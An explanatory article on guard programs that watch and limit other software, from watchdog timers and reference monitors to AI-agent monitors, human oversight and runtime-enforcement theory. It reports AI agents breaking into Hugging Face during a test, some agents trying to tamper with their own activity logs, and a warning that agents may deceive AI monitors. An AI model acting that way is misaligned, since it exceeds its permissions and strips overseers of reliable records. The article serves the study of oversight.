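# Software Guards over Other Software: Monitors, Watchdogs and Automatic Limits on Algorithms

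## What is a guard program?

A guard program, or guard, is a program that observes another program and can report on it, change what it does or stop it. The observed program is called the guarded system. Engineers have long used guards in industrial controllers, spacecraft, cars and stock exchanges. More recently, developers have used them with AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment service. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni have proposed guards as a general way to keep automated systems within limits. Most of the vocabulary for discussing their proposal comes from two older fields, embedded control and computer security.

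The definition requires a guard to be separate because a check inside a program tends to fail when the program fails. Nearly every program contains some checks on its own behaviour. Clementine, an American probe launched in January 1994, mapped the Moon for two months and then set out for an asteroid. Its flight software included a time limit on thruster firing, in case a fault left a thruster on. On 7 May the software hung, apparently with one or more thrusters open, so the time limit stopped working too. According to Ganssle (2011), in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, controllers on Earth sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect before a hardware reset closed the valves. By then the probe was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute with almost no fuel left, and it could no longer visit the asteroid. Ganssle, an engineer, gives a second-hand account, but *Lessons Learned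 from the Clementine Mission* also attributes the loss of a planned tracking test to a software error.

A smaller and more domestic example will help with the rest of the vocabulary. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a mathematical study of guards for AI agents, describes an assistant that acts for one user through tools. One tool sends an email, given a recipient and a text. Another transfers money, given a recipient and an amount. The assistant has to obey three rules:

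- It must never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient must never add up to more than a fixed cap in one day.
- After the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further.

A precise statement of what a system may and may not do, such as these three rules taken together, is a policy.

A guard on this assistant observes, decides and then acts. Suppose the daily cap is $500, a plumber has already received $300 today, and the assistant proposes to send the plumber another $250. The guard observes the proposal before it reaches the bank. It decides by comparing the new total, $550, with the cap. Then it acts by blocking the transfer. Ray's model also lets a guard replace the proposed action with a different one.

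Guards differ in what they can do at the last step. A monitor only observes and reports. If the guard on the assistant were a monitor, it would record the $550 payment to the plumber, and someone would read the record after the money had gone. An enforcer can block, replace or halt actions, so it could prevent the payment. A watchdog acts only when an expected sign of normal operation fails to arrive. Real products often combine these roles, and their names don't reliably indicate which ones they play.

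### The watchdog timer

The simplest guard in wide use is the watchdog timer, a countdown that restarts a computer unless the computer keeps resetting it. For example, Westermo, which makes industrial network equipment, uses a countdown of 60 seconds by default and a reset signal every 20 seconds.

The counter starts at 60 and drops by one each second. Every 20 seconds, when it reaches 40, a small program on the device sends a signal that resets it to 60 (engineers call this "kicking" the watchdog). In normal operation this repeats for years. Suppose the device's software freezes 45 seconds after the counter first started. The last signal went out at second 40, so the counter reaches zero at second 100 and the watchdog restarts the device, which has been frozen for 55 seconds. With these settings, a freeze that stops the signal lasts between 40 and 60 seconds, depending on when in the cycle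 it begins. A shorter countdown would reduce the delay, but it would also restart devices that were only busy.

The reaction is fixed in advance, and CentOS, a Linux project, describes its purpose as restoring the system to a working state. The procedure does not depend on what the device is for. Much of the timer's appeal is that the same one will work in a network switch or a Mars lander.

Restarting a frozen system is often enough to recover it. Clementine's processor had a built-in watchdog timer, but the project left it unused over the objections of the lead software designer. The software team later thought that a simple watchdog might not have caught Clementine's failure. The software of Pathfinder, a later mission to Mars, also hung, but a working watchdog saved the mission, and engineers found the bug and sent up corrected code.

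The main limitation of a watchdog timer is that it only tests whether a signal arrives, so it cannot detect a system that is running but malfunctioning. Ganssle passes on a reader's account of a kitchen extractor fan that went wrong while he was cooking. Every speed button produced high speed, the lights flashed, and the fan and lights came on at random for the rest of the evening, until the owner cut the power at the breaker panel. The fan's controller was still running in some fashion, and Ganssle questions whether a simple timer would have tripped. In a computer that runs several tasks at once, the task that sends the signal may also keep running after all the others have stopped.

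Engineers have found ways to make watchdogs catch more crashes. Some watchdogs trip when a signal comes too early as well as too late, since a crashed program is unlikely to send signals at the right intervals by accident. Careful designers also make the signal depend on evidence from every task. But these measures don't catch a program that completes all its tasks on schedule and produces the wrong result. The assistant in the example could email a customer list to a stranger while still sending every reset signal on time.

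### The reference monitor

To stop that email, a guard has to examine the actions themselves, and the classic account of what this requires comes from military computing. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but a user with a legitimate account might write a program to reach files they had no right to see. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the solution that a panel of specialists recommended, the reference monitor. This mechanism checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list amounts to a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Despite its name, the reference monitor is an enforcer in the sense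 given above, because it blocks any attempt that fails the check.

Anderson attached three requirements to the idea, and engineers can put the same three to any guard.

**It must always be invoked.** Checking some routes to a file gives little protection if others stay open. Anderson concludes that any program that runs without the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other requirements itself. Three years later, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this one of their general design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, under the name "complete mediation". Coverage is the share of relevant actions that a guard gets to check. If the assistant can also pay people through a web browser, a guard on the transfer tool has incomplete coverage, even if it checks every transfer correctly.

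**It must be tamper proof.** If the guarded system can alter the guard or undo its actions, the guard works only until the system does so, which can happen by accident. Ganssle once saw this in an industrial gauge that measured hot steel with gamma rays. The code crashed, and the watchdog correctly closed the lead shutter over the radioactive source. But the crashed code was still executing instructions, and it made the watchdog reopen the shutter while a company vice-president had his head in the path of the beam. Linux has a milder version of the problem. *The Linux Watchdog driver API* (Weingel, 2002) explains that the watchdog may switch off when the program that sends it signals closes its connection, so a crash in that program can disable the protection against crashes. A configuration option prevents anything from stopping the watchdog once it has started. For the assistant, being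 tamper proof means keeping the cap and the list of approved recipients where the assistant cannot write to them.

**A guard must be small enough to check completely.** A guard with a hidden fault may be worse than none, because people rely on it. Anderson observes that teams hired to attack a system can find flaws, but that when they find none, the system's security is still unknown. He wanted a mechanism that people could analyse and test completely, which he equates in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) with being able to prove it correct.

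The systems of the day failed on all three counts. Anderson's example is GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs called on the operating system for tasks such as reading and writing files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the guard, then the guard and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to check. Several teams had also already broken in, which showed that the system was open to tampering. Anderson thought it unlikely that designers could repair such a system by adding security afterwards, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to put guards around existing software.

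Even a perfect reference monitor relies on other safeguards. Anderson's concept assumes that the computer has correctly identified its users, that the machines and communication lines are physically secure, and that the hardware works. For example, a guard can hold the assistant to its list of approved recipients, but it will enforce that list even if an impostor wrote it.

### False alarms, misses and safe defaults

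Two of the assistant's three rules suit a guard of Anderson's kind well. For the cap, the guard keeps a running total per recipient per day and allows a transfer only if it would not push that total above the cap. The guard needs a clock that the assistant cannot change, because otherwise the assistant could start a new "day" at any moment. For revocation, the guard needs to store only whether the user has withdrawn access. Both checks are exact and fit in a few lines of code that a person could read and test in an afternoon.

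Checking whether an address is on the approved list is easy, but the rule about personal data is harder to apply because no list or calculation establishes whether a message contains any. A pattern search would find a telephone number but would probably miss a remark that the user's sister has started chemotherapy. Somebody or something has to judge what the text means, so Ray treats this part of the rule as a matter for a fallible judge. In practice the judge is often a learned guard, whose judgement comes from a trained model rather than written rules. Such a model falls far short of Anderson's third requirement.

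A fallible guard makes errors of two kinds. A false alarm is an acceptable action that the guard flags or blocks, and a miss is an unacceptable action that it lets through. Ray defines a rate for each. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the judge objects, given that nothing is wrong. The miss rate is the probability that it fails to object, given that something is wrong. Because the two rates refer to different groups of actions, small percentages can mislead. Take 10,000 emails, of which 50 would break the rule, and a guard with a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. It stops 45 of the 50 bad emails and misses 5. It also stops about 100 of the 9,950 acceptable ones, so roughly two-thirds of everything it blocks is harmless. (The figures are invented, but whenever violations are rare the result will look something like this.)

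The two rates also trade off against each other. A typical judge scores each action for how suspicious it looks and objects when the score is above some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more innocent emails. Ray shows that, for a fixed body of information, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false-alarm rate, however cleverly the guard processes that information. Better information might lower that limit, for instance if the guard could see who the recipient is and what the user asked for. The result assumes that the guard's decisions do not affect what it gets to see, which is false when an assistant rewrites a blocked email and tries again.

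A safe default is the state the system falls back to when the guard objects or cannot reach a decision. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, so that anything not explicitly permitted is forbidden. The assistant's list of approved recipients works this way, since it excludes new addresses until they are approved. Ray shows that, for rules that something bad must never happen, blocking is always a safe default in the limited sense that doing nothing cannot break the rule if the actions so far have followed it.

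The sense is limited because the proof covers only violations of the rule and leaves out the harm caused by delay. A blocked rent payment may leave the user with a late fee or worse. Some systems cannot safely do nothing. The gamma-ray gauge could close its shutter and wait, but a pacemaker that restarts itself has to be running again within a heartbeat, and Ganssle suggests backup hardware to supply the beats in the meantime. A guard that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero, and Ray notes that an assistant that never sends anything can sometimes meet a formal guarantee about misses.

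## Why automate the limits instead of leaving them to people?

The assistant's user could personally approve every email and payment instead of relying on a guard. Many AI agents work this way by default, and policies on automated systems often call for a "human in the loop", a person who supervises the system and can overrule it. In 2016 Amitai and Oren Etzioni argued that people can no longer supervise these systems unaided. Later evidence mostly supports their claim that human supervision is weak, but gives less support to their remedy.

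### The Etzionis' proposal

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), the Etzionis' opinion piece for computer scientists, divides AI programs into two classes. Operational programs do tasks such as driving a car or deciding on loans. Oversight programs, which the Etzionis call AI Guardians, check whether operational programs have strayed too far from their programmers' guidelines and correct them if they have. The Etzionis base this division on the workplace, where supervisors and accountants oversee the people doing the work.

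Oren Etzioni had already worked on a related idea in 1994, when he and fellow computer scientist Daniel Weld published *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They tried to define harm precisely enough for a program to avoid it when planning its actions. Their limit was part of the planning program, whereas an AI Guardian is a separate program.

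The Etzionis' first reason for having software oversee AI systems is that many of these systems keep learning after release, so they may drift from their original guidelines. A self-driving car might learn to speed from other cars that break the speed limit. In their law-review article *Keeping AI Legal* (2016), the Etzionis conclude that nobody can simply test such a car, certify it and release it. This concern applies less to language models, which developers usually freeze before release, so the model itself doesn't learn from use. But an agent's powers can grow even when its model stays the same. Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express in 2026 that agents gain access to more tools over time without anyone reassessing whether the original task calls for them.

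The second reason is opacity, which the Etzionis illustrate with an imagined lawsuit. Black applicants sue a bank for refusing them loans more often than it refuses white applicants. The bank answers that a program has made these decisions for three years, and that the bank had ruled out the use of race or any stand-in for it, such as zip code. The applicants then show that the bank turned them down while lending to white applicants whose credit scores were no better. The court must decide whether somebody programmed the software to discriminate or whether it picked up the pattern from its data, and no human expert can find out by reading the program. The Etzionis conclude that the court needs one AI program to examine another. The example partly undercuts this conclusion, because the applicants proved the discrimination by comparing credit scores, without any AI, and people can often check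 what an opaque system does even when they can't explain why.

Lastly, these systems act on their own, often faster than a person could step in. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, the Etzionis consider an autonomous weapon on a mission when a child runs into the target area. They argue that only software could stop the strike in time. This argument from speed is the hardest part of their case to answer, since no training would make a human supervisor quick enough. Their other example, automatic emergency brakes, fits their case less well. They cite the brakes as AI that needs oversight, since some drivers say they stop cars for no good reason. But an automatic brake is itself a limit on the driver, so the example also shows a guard raising false alarms.

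The Etzionis describe five kinds of guardian:

| Kind | The Etzionis' example | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out whether sabotage, a design flaw or faulty software caused a series of drone crashes | After the event |
| Auditor | Reviews the treatment advice that a hospital's software gives for patients in intensive care | After the event |
| Monitor | Rides along in a self-driving car so that the car's learning does not lead it to speed | While the system runs |
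| Enforcer | Warns a military contractor about repeated hacking, then alerts its clients or suspends its clearance | After ignored warnings |
| Ethics bot | Infers a person's values from past behaviour and tells their financial program to buy green investments | Before and during use |

Only the car's monitor is clearly what an engineer would call a guard, and it would have to be an enforcer in the usual sense to prevent speeding. The interrogator and the auditor investigate, the Etzionis' enforcer acts against a company, and their ethics bot supplies preferences more than limits. The proposal therefore covers much more than programs that watch and stop other programs, and evidence about one kind of guardian may apply only weakly to the others.

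The Etzionis also wanted their guardians to leave operational programs some latitude, because they thought strict controls would keep the programs from learning and making their own decisions. *Keeping AI Legal* supports similar latitude for human users. A passenger rushing to hospital should be able to make a self-driving car exceed the speed limit, and if the passenger then drives dangerously, software could steer the car to the roadside and stop it. The software would have to distinguish an emergency from a joyride, which takes more than comparing the car's speed with the limit.

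### How well do people supervise machines?

The Etzionis expected guardians to be cheaper than human inspectors and never to tire, but they offered no experiments on human supervisors. Psychologists had already run some. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task that included watching gauges and responding to events. Some volunteers also had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that monitored the system and recommended responses. When the aid failed to announce an event, these volunteers missed it more often than those who had only the gauges. Some also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when the gauges plainly contradicted them. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

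The experiment counts against both leaving limits to people and automating them. It shows that people supervise automation badly, but the automation they supervised was itself a monitor. A guard that reports to a person may therefore make that person less likely to catch what the guard misses.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Rather than propose a second algorithm as the remedy, he wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that evidence supports the planned oversight. Not using a system is one reasonable response when nobody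 can supervise it properly.

AI agents may make supervision harder still. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the design of current agents weakens the skills that oversight needs. According to a summary by the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, reviewers have to judge a long process they didn't carry out, which can be harder than doing part of the work. New steps may arrive faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers fall back on cues such as fluent wording or the presence of sources, and give each request less attention than the one before. They also have little reason to practise the skills they would need in a rare, difficult case. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, points out that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of practice in 1983.

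Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if 93% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share. A better test would be to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approve.

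Mitchell and colleagues want designers to support the human reviewer. They suggest, among other things, that people state their reasons before approving an action, at least when the action matters. This would slow the work down, partly on purpose. The rule seems sensible for a large bank transfer but unworkable for an agent that takes thousands of small steps a day.

Automated monitors create a related problem for companies that already use them, because somebody has to go through every false alarm. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false alarms, and routinely miss critical signals. They also report that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout.

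The volume of material gives the clearest support to the Etzionis. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, then had to work out what the agents had done. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the transcripts averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to finish them. The investigators used AI instead, at a cost of about $400,000.

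The investigators weren't comfortable with the result. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. In *digital pantograph*, Sloan points out a less obvious drawback. A language model that reads a pile of documents will answer an investigator's questions, but a person who reads them also comes up with new ones.

Automation can at least reduce how much reaches the slower and more expensive checks. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, sells a guard for coding agents. The company says in *Announcing Watcher Live* that fixed rules settle 55% of the actions in its own internal traffic and that a cheap language model sends about 6% of all actions on to a stronger one. Out of 10,000 actions, rules would settle 5,500, the cheap model would clear about 3,900, and the stronger model would examine about 600. These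 figures come from the seller and don't show how many of the cleared actions were harmful.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law has kept people in charge of supervision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

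- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes listed uses such as assessing a person's creditworthiness, so it would probably cover the Etzionis' imagined loan program. It generally wouldn't cover an assistant that sends one person's emails.

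These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

An automated guard can help a company meet Article 14 by detecting abnormal behaviour that a person would overlook, holding an action until someone has reviewed it, and carrying out the safe halt. On a plain reading, it can't replace the human overseer, because the article requires oversight by natural persons. Even if the guard blocked every forbidden action, the company would still need people who understood the system and could overrule it. The requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias also applies to the guard, since an overseer who looks only at what the guard flags is in the same position as Skitka's volunteers. A company could formally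 satisfy much of the article with the kind of reviewer Green describes, who has the authority to intervene but no realistic chance of knowing when to.

### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft made the Etzionis' argument again in 2026, while announcing new security products. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools* reports a blog post by Nadim Abdo, the Microsoft vice-president responsible for identity and network access. Abdo argued that an agent needs broad permissions to be useful, but can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority," he wrote. He argued that the controls on what it can reach, what it can do and whether it keeps running should sit outside the model, where it can't bypass or tamper with them. Anderson set much the same conditions for his reference monitor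 in 1972.

Microsoft's answer has two layers. The first is a set of fixed controls over areas such as identity, permissions, data and networks. For example, the company's "Dynamic Permissions" limit an agent to the access it needs for each task. The second layer is Guardian Agents, AI agents that help security teams follow other agents at machine speed. When the risk appears to rise, the system can restrict permissions, block certain operations or ask a person for approval. In extreme cases it can stop and isolate an agent.

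Abdo's argument supports the fixed controls better than it supports the Guardian Agents. If a model can make mistakes or be manipulated, so can a model that acts as a guard, even one outside the guarded system. Microsoft replies that fixed controls and independent evidence should surround every model. That principle is sound, but it means that dependable protection has to come from the fixed controls.

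Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells both AI agents and the tools for controlling them. It had already announced security updates for agents across five product lines in November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft leans hard on autonomous security for AI agents* (2025). TechRadar's account of the new tools includes no false-alarm or miss rates. The argument may still be right, but the launch isn't evidence that the guards work.

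### Objections to automated guards

Simon Willison, a technology blogger, doubts that one AI should watch another. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports his warning that an agent doing something malicious might try to deceive an AI that it suspects is watching. He would prefer detailed logs of what an agent does, which people can process with ordinary software. He thinks much of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 was a failure of basic security, because neither company watched its agents' network traffic closely enough. According to Inc. Russia, Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, similarly says that companies should apply to agents the same principles they use to control ordinary users' network access.

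Willison objects only to learned guards. He too is asking for automated guards, since a program that logs network traffic is a monitor and an access list that software applies is an enforcer. The logs would have to be tamper-proof, though. Arora told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with their own activity records. A network traffic log kept by a separate machine is much safer from tampering.

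There are two replies to Willison. Apollo Research argues in *Watcher* that fixed lists of allowed and forbidden commands miss most real risk, because the danger of a command depends on its context. Uploading code, for example, can be routine or a leak, depending on what the code is and where it goes. Srikumar and Nguyen argue more generally that constraints work only against failures that somebody predicted, while monitoring can catch the rest. Both replies have some force, but neither shows that a learned guard would notice an unpredicted failure. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* accepts that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but denies that thirty-year-old security practice will be enough for more capable agents.

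Another objection is that guards blur responsibility. If the assistant sends a customer list to a stranger, the blame could fall on the company that built it, the firm that deployed it, the supplier of the guard or the employee who clicked "approve". Mitchell and colleagues observe that oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to do it. The Etzionis answer that the people who build and use these systems remain responsible for them and keep the final authority, but that principle leaves open how to divide the blame among them. AI as Normal Technology is firmer, proposing that AI companies be liable for what their agents do and that lawmakers make this explicit. This would also give the companies a reason to pay for guards that work.

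A deeper problem is that laws and values are hard to turn into rules a program can apply. The Etzionis knew this, and suggested that researchers could try to formalise concepts such as harm or train models on examples of legal and ethical dilemmas. Even the speed limit, their favourite example, is complicated, because they want a guardian to keep the car below the limit but also want the car to speed when a passenger is seriously ill. *Keeping AI Legal* also mentions a Californian policeman who stopped a Google self-driving car for going too slowly. Ethics bots avoid written rules by learning from a person's conduct, but conduct is a poor guide to the values of anyone who regularly does things they regret.

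A guard doesn't need a complete theory of law or ethics to be useful. It needs some limits that are clear enough to check, and people can set many of these in advance. Arora warns that organisations often deploy agents without specifying what the agents may do, then buy monitoring tools that can only check behaviour against a vague standard. A guard can enforce a $500 daily cap on payments, but an instruction to be careful with the user's money doesn't specify which payments to block.

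## Which rules can a guard enforce while a system runs?

Some rules are clear but impossible for a guard to enforce. Suppose the user of the email and payments assistant adds a fourth rule, that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A missing confirmation may still come later, so the guard can never establish that the assistant has broken the rule. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which rules a guard cannot enforce, and the answer depends on what the guard can do to the actions it sees.

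They describe a system's behaviour as a sequence of actions. One run of the assistant might consist of an email to Anna, then a $60 transfer to the plumber, then a $30 transfer to the plumber. A system that never stops produces an infinite sequence. A policy is a set of allowed sequences. While the system runs, the guard has seen only the beginning of one sequence, called a prefix.

Some rules don't fit this description. The Etzionis' imagined bank said that its loan program took no account of race. No single run can show whether that is true, because the claim is that the program would have made the same decision if the applicant's race had been different. Computer scientists call such rules information-flow policies, and a guard that only watches one run at a time can't enforce them directly. It may be able to enforce a stricter rule instead. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer,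 Ligatti and Walker, 2002) suggested access control as a substitute, on the assumption that a program can't use information it never receives. The bank tried something similar when it ruled out race and zip codes, but other data about an applicant can still stand in for race.

### Safety and liveness

Rules that apply to each run separately come in two basic kinds. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave formal definitions of both. Write P(σ) to mean that the sequence σ obeys the rule, and σ′ ≼ σ to mean that σ′ is a prefix of σ. The rule is a safety property if

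∀σ: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃ finite σ′ ≼ σ such that ∀τ with σ′ ≼ τ: ¬P(τ).

A rule is a safety property if every sequence that breaks it has a finite beginning after which nothing can undo the violation. The daily cap is a safety property because once the assistant has sent the plumber more than the cap allows, no later action can undo the breach.

The rule is a liveness property if

∀ finite σ: ∃τ with σ ≼ τ such that P(τ).

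A rule is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that obeys it. The confirmation rule is a liveness property because the assistant can always supply any missing confirmations later.

Many rules are neither pure safety properties nor pure liveness properties. "Stay under the cap, and confirm every payment eventually" combines the two. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in 1985 that every property can be split into one safety property and one liveness property. A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Confirm every payment within an hour" is a safety property because a violation can be detected as soon as the hour is up.

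### Guards that can only halt the system

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised the rules that a guard can enforce by watching a program's actions and halting the program when necessary. He found that such a guard can enforce nothing beyond safety properties. The lecture slides *Execution Monitoring* reproduce his argument and add three sample rules for a program that has a secret channel and a public one. The argument places three conditions on an enforceable rule:

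1. **The rule must apply to each run by itself**, since the guard sees only one run. This excludes the sample rule that public output must not depend on secret input, which is an information-flow policy.
2. **The rule must not rely on later actions to repair a violation.** The guard can't see the future, and the program might stop at any point. If the run so far would be unacceptable as a complete run, the guard has to reject it now. This excludes the sample rule that the program must copy all public output to the secret channel, at least if the copy may come after the output.
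3. **Every violation must show after a finite number of actions**, because a guard that waits forever never halts anything.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property. Of the sample rules, only "no public output after secret input" meets all three. The guard records whether the program has read anything secret and, if so, halts the program when it next tries to use the public channel.

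Schneider's result is an upper limit on what a guard can enforce, and Ligatti and colleagues made it exact. They required a guard to be sound, meaning that whatever gets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that a run that already obeys the rule comes through unchanged. Transparency rules out a guard that blocks everything. A guard that can only halt the system can meet both requirements if and only if the rule is a safety property, it allows the system to do nothing, and a program can decide whether any given finite sequence obeys it.

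Schneider also described a simple machine for enforcing safety properties, the security automaton. It has a set of states and a table or formula that gives the next state for each action. If there is no next state, the automaton stops the program. For the daily cap, the state can be the total that one recipient has received today. Take a cap of $100, to keep the numbers small. The automaton starts in state 0. When the assistant proposes a transfer of v dollars in state s, the automaton moves to state s + v if that is at most 100, and otherwise has no move. Three transfers to the plumber would go as follows:

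| Proposed transfer | State before | s + v | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0 | 60 | Allow | 60 |
| $30 | 60 | 90 | Allow | 90 |
| $20 | 90 | 110 | Block | 90 |

A guard of Schneider's kind would halt the assistant at the third transfer. A milder guard would refuse only that transfer and stay in state 90, so it would still allow a later payment of $10. Neither guard has to store the history of payments, because the running total is enough to decide on the next one.

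### Guards that can hold back or add actions

Many real guards can do more than halt a program. Bauer and colleagues also let the guard suppress an action, so that the action has no effect while the program continues, or insert an action that the program never requested. They called a guard that can do both an edit automaton.

Their example is a market where customers take apples and pay for them, in either order. The rule is that every customer who takes n apples must pay for n apples. When a customer takes apples, the guard suppresses the action and waits. If the customer's next action is to pay for the same number, the guard releases both actions together. If the customer does anything else, the guard issues a warning and cancels the transaction. Outside observers therefore never see apples leave without payment. A guard that could only halt would either stop an honest customer who was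 about to pay or let a thief go.

Ligatti and colleagues generalised this trick. The guard withholds the program's actions while letting the program continue as if they had been accepted, and releases them once the sequence so far obeys the rule. This method can enforce every safety property and some liveness properties. One of their examples is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. The guard withholds every action until the program requests the audit and then releases them all, so none of them take effect if the request never comes.

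The method works for rules called renewal properties, which allow an infinite sequence exactly when they allow infinitely many of its prefixes. In any acceptable run, the guard therefore keeps reaching points where it can release what it has withheld. The method fails for the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. Suppose a program opens files 1 and 2, closes file 1, opens file 3, closes file 2, opens file 4, and continues this way forever. It eventually closes every file, so the run is acceptable. But after the start at least one file is always open, so the guard never reaches a point where the rule is satisfied, and it would withhold the program's actions forever.

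Edit automata can enforce more rules than Schneider's guard largely because they may delay actions. In their 2002 paper, Bauer and colleagues used a stricter definition of enforcement, under which the guard must pass on acceptable actions one by one as the program produces them. Under that definition, edit automata could enforce only safety properties, unless the guard had advance information about which runs were possible. Even modest information can be enough. For example, if every run is known to end with a stop signal, the guard can wait for the signal and then release any resource that the program has not released.

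A guard often can't delay an action either. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a guard can't hold back an email until it sees whether the program misuses the reply. The recipient is outside the guard's control and has to receive the real email before replying. A guard also can't always insert actions. If an action needs a cryptographic signature, a guard without the key can't perform it on the program's behalf.

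### Actions that a guard can see but not stop

A guard may also be unable to prevent an action at all. In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divided actions into those that a guard can control and those that it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. They compared two rules that look much alike:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
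- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units, unless it stops in the meantime.

The login rule and the delivery rule are both safety properties, but a guard can enforce only the login rule. After a failed login, the guard counts clock ticks and refuses every login until enough have passed. Under the delivery rule, if three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the system has not yet broken the rule, because a delivery may still come before the fourth tick. If the fourth tick comes first, the system breaks the rule, and the guard can't prevent this because it can't stop time.

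Basin and colleagues proved a general result that refines Schneider's. A guard can enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets three conditions. Every violation must occur at an action the guard could have prevented, doing nothing must be acceptable, and a program must be able to decide whether a finite run is the beginning of an acceptable one.

The assistant's revocation rule has the same form as the login rule. The guard can't and shouldn't stop the user from withdrawing access, but it can block every later email. The rule "Confirm every payment within an hour" has the same form as the delivery rule, so a guard that can only block can't enforce it without extra restrictions. It could enforce a stricter rule, for instance by blocking any payment that isn't already confirmed. The assistant would then never miss the deadline, but the guard would also block payments that the assistant would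 have confirmed on time.

In another example from the same paper, a system that fails must undo its previous steps in reverse order before it does anything else. A guard could enforce this rule if it could prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure partway through the undoing would break the rule. Undo procedures are a common safeguard, so this result is a problem for anyone who wants a guard to guarantee them.

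Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, combine these ideas by asking separately whether a guard can stop an action and whether it can add one. This gives four types of action:

| Type | Can the guard stop it? | Can the guard add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before a request is processed |
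| Observable | No | No | A clock tick |

In Schneider's model every action is suppressible, and in the 2005 model of edit automata every action is controllable. Real systems have a mixture, and an action's type also depends on the guard's setup. A guard could add a transfer if it had its own access to the user's bank account, but not if it only inspected the assistant's requests.

### Actions that nobody can undo

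These limits are more pressing for AI agents because they send emails and move money, which nobody can reliably undo. Ray's July 2026 preprint applies the older theory to these agents. Its guard, which Ray calls a gate, can allow, block or replace each proposed action. Ray requires soundness and a strict form of transparency, under which the gate may never block, alter or delay any action in an acceptable run.

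The main theorem states that a gate can enforce a policy exactly when two conditions hold. The policy must be a safety property, and the gate's own machinery must be able to recognise which histories are still acceptable. That machinery consists of a finite set of states, some memory for items such as names, and counters for totals. (The theorem leaves out policies that no run could satisfy, and it assumes a judge that never errs about matters such as whether an email contains personal data.)

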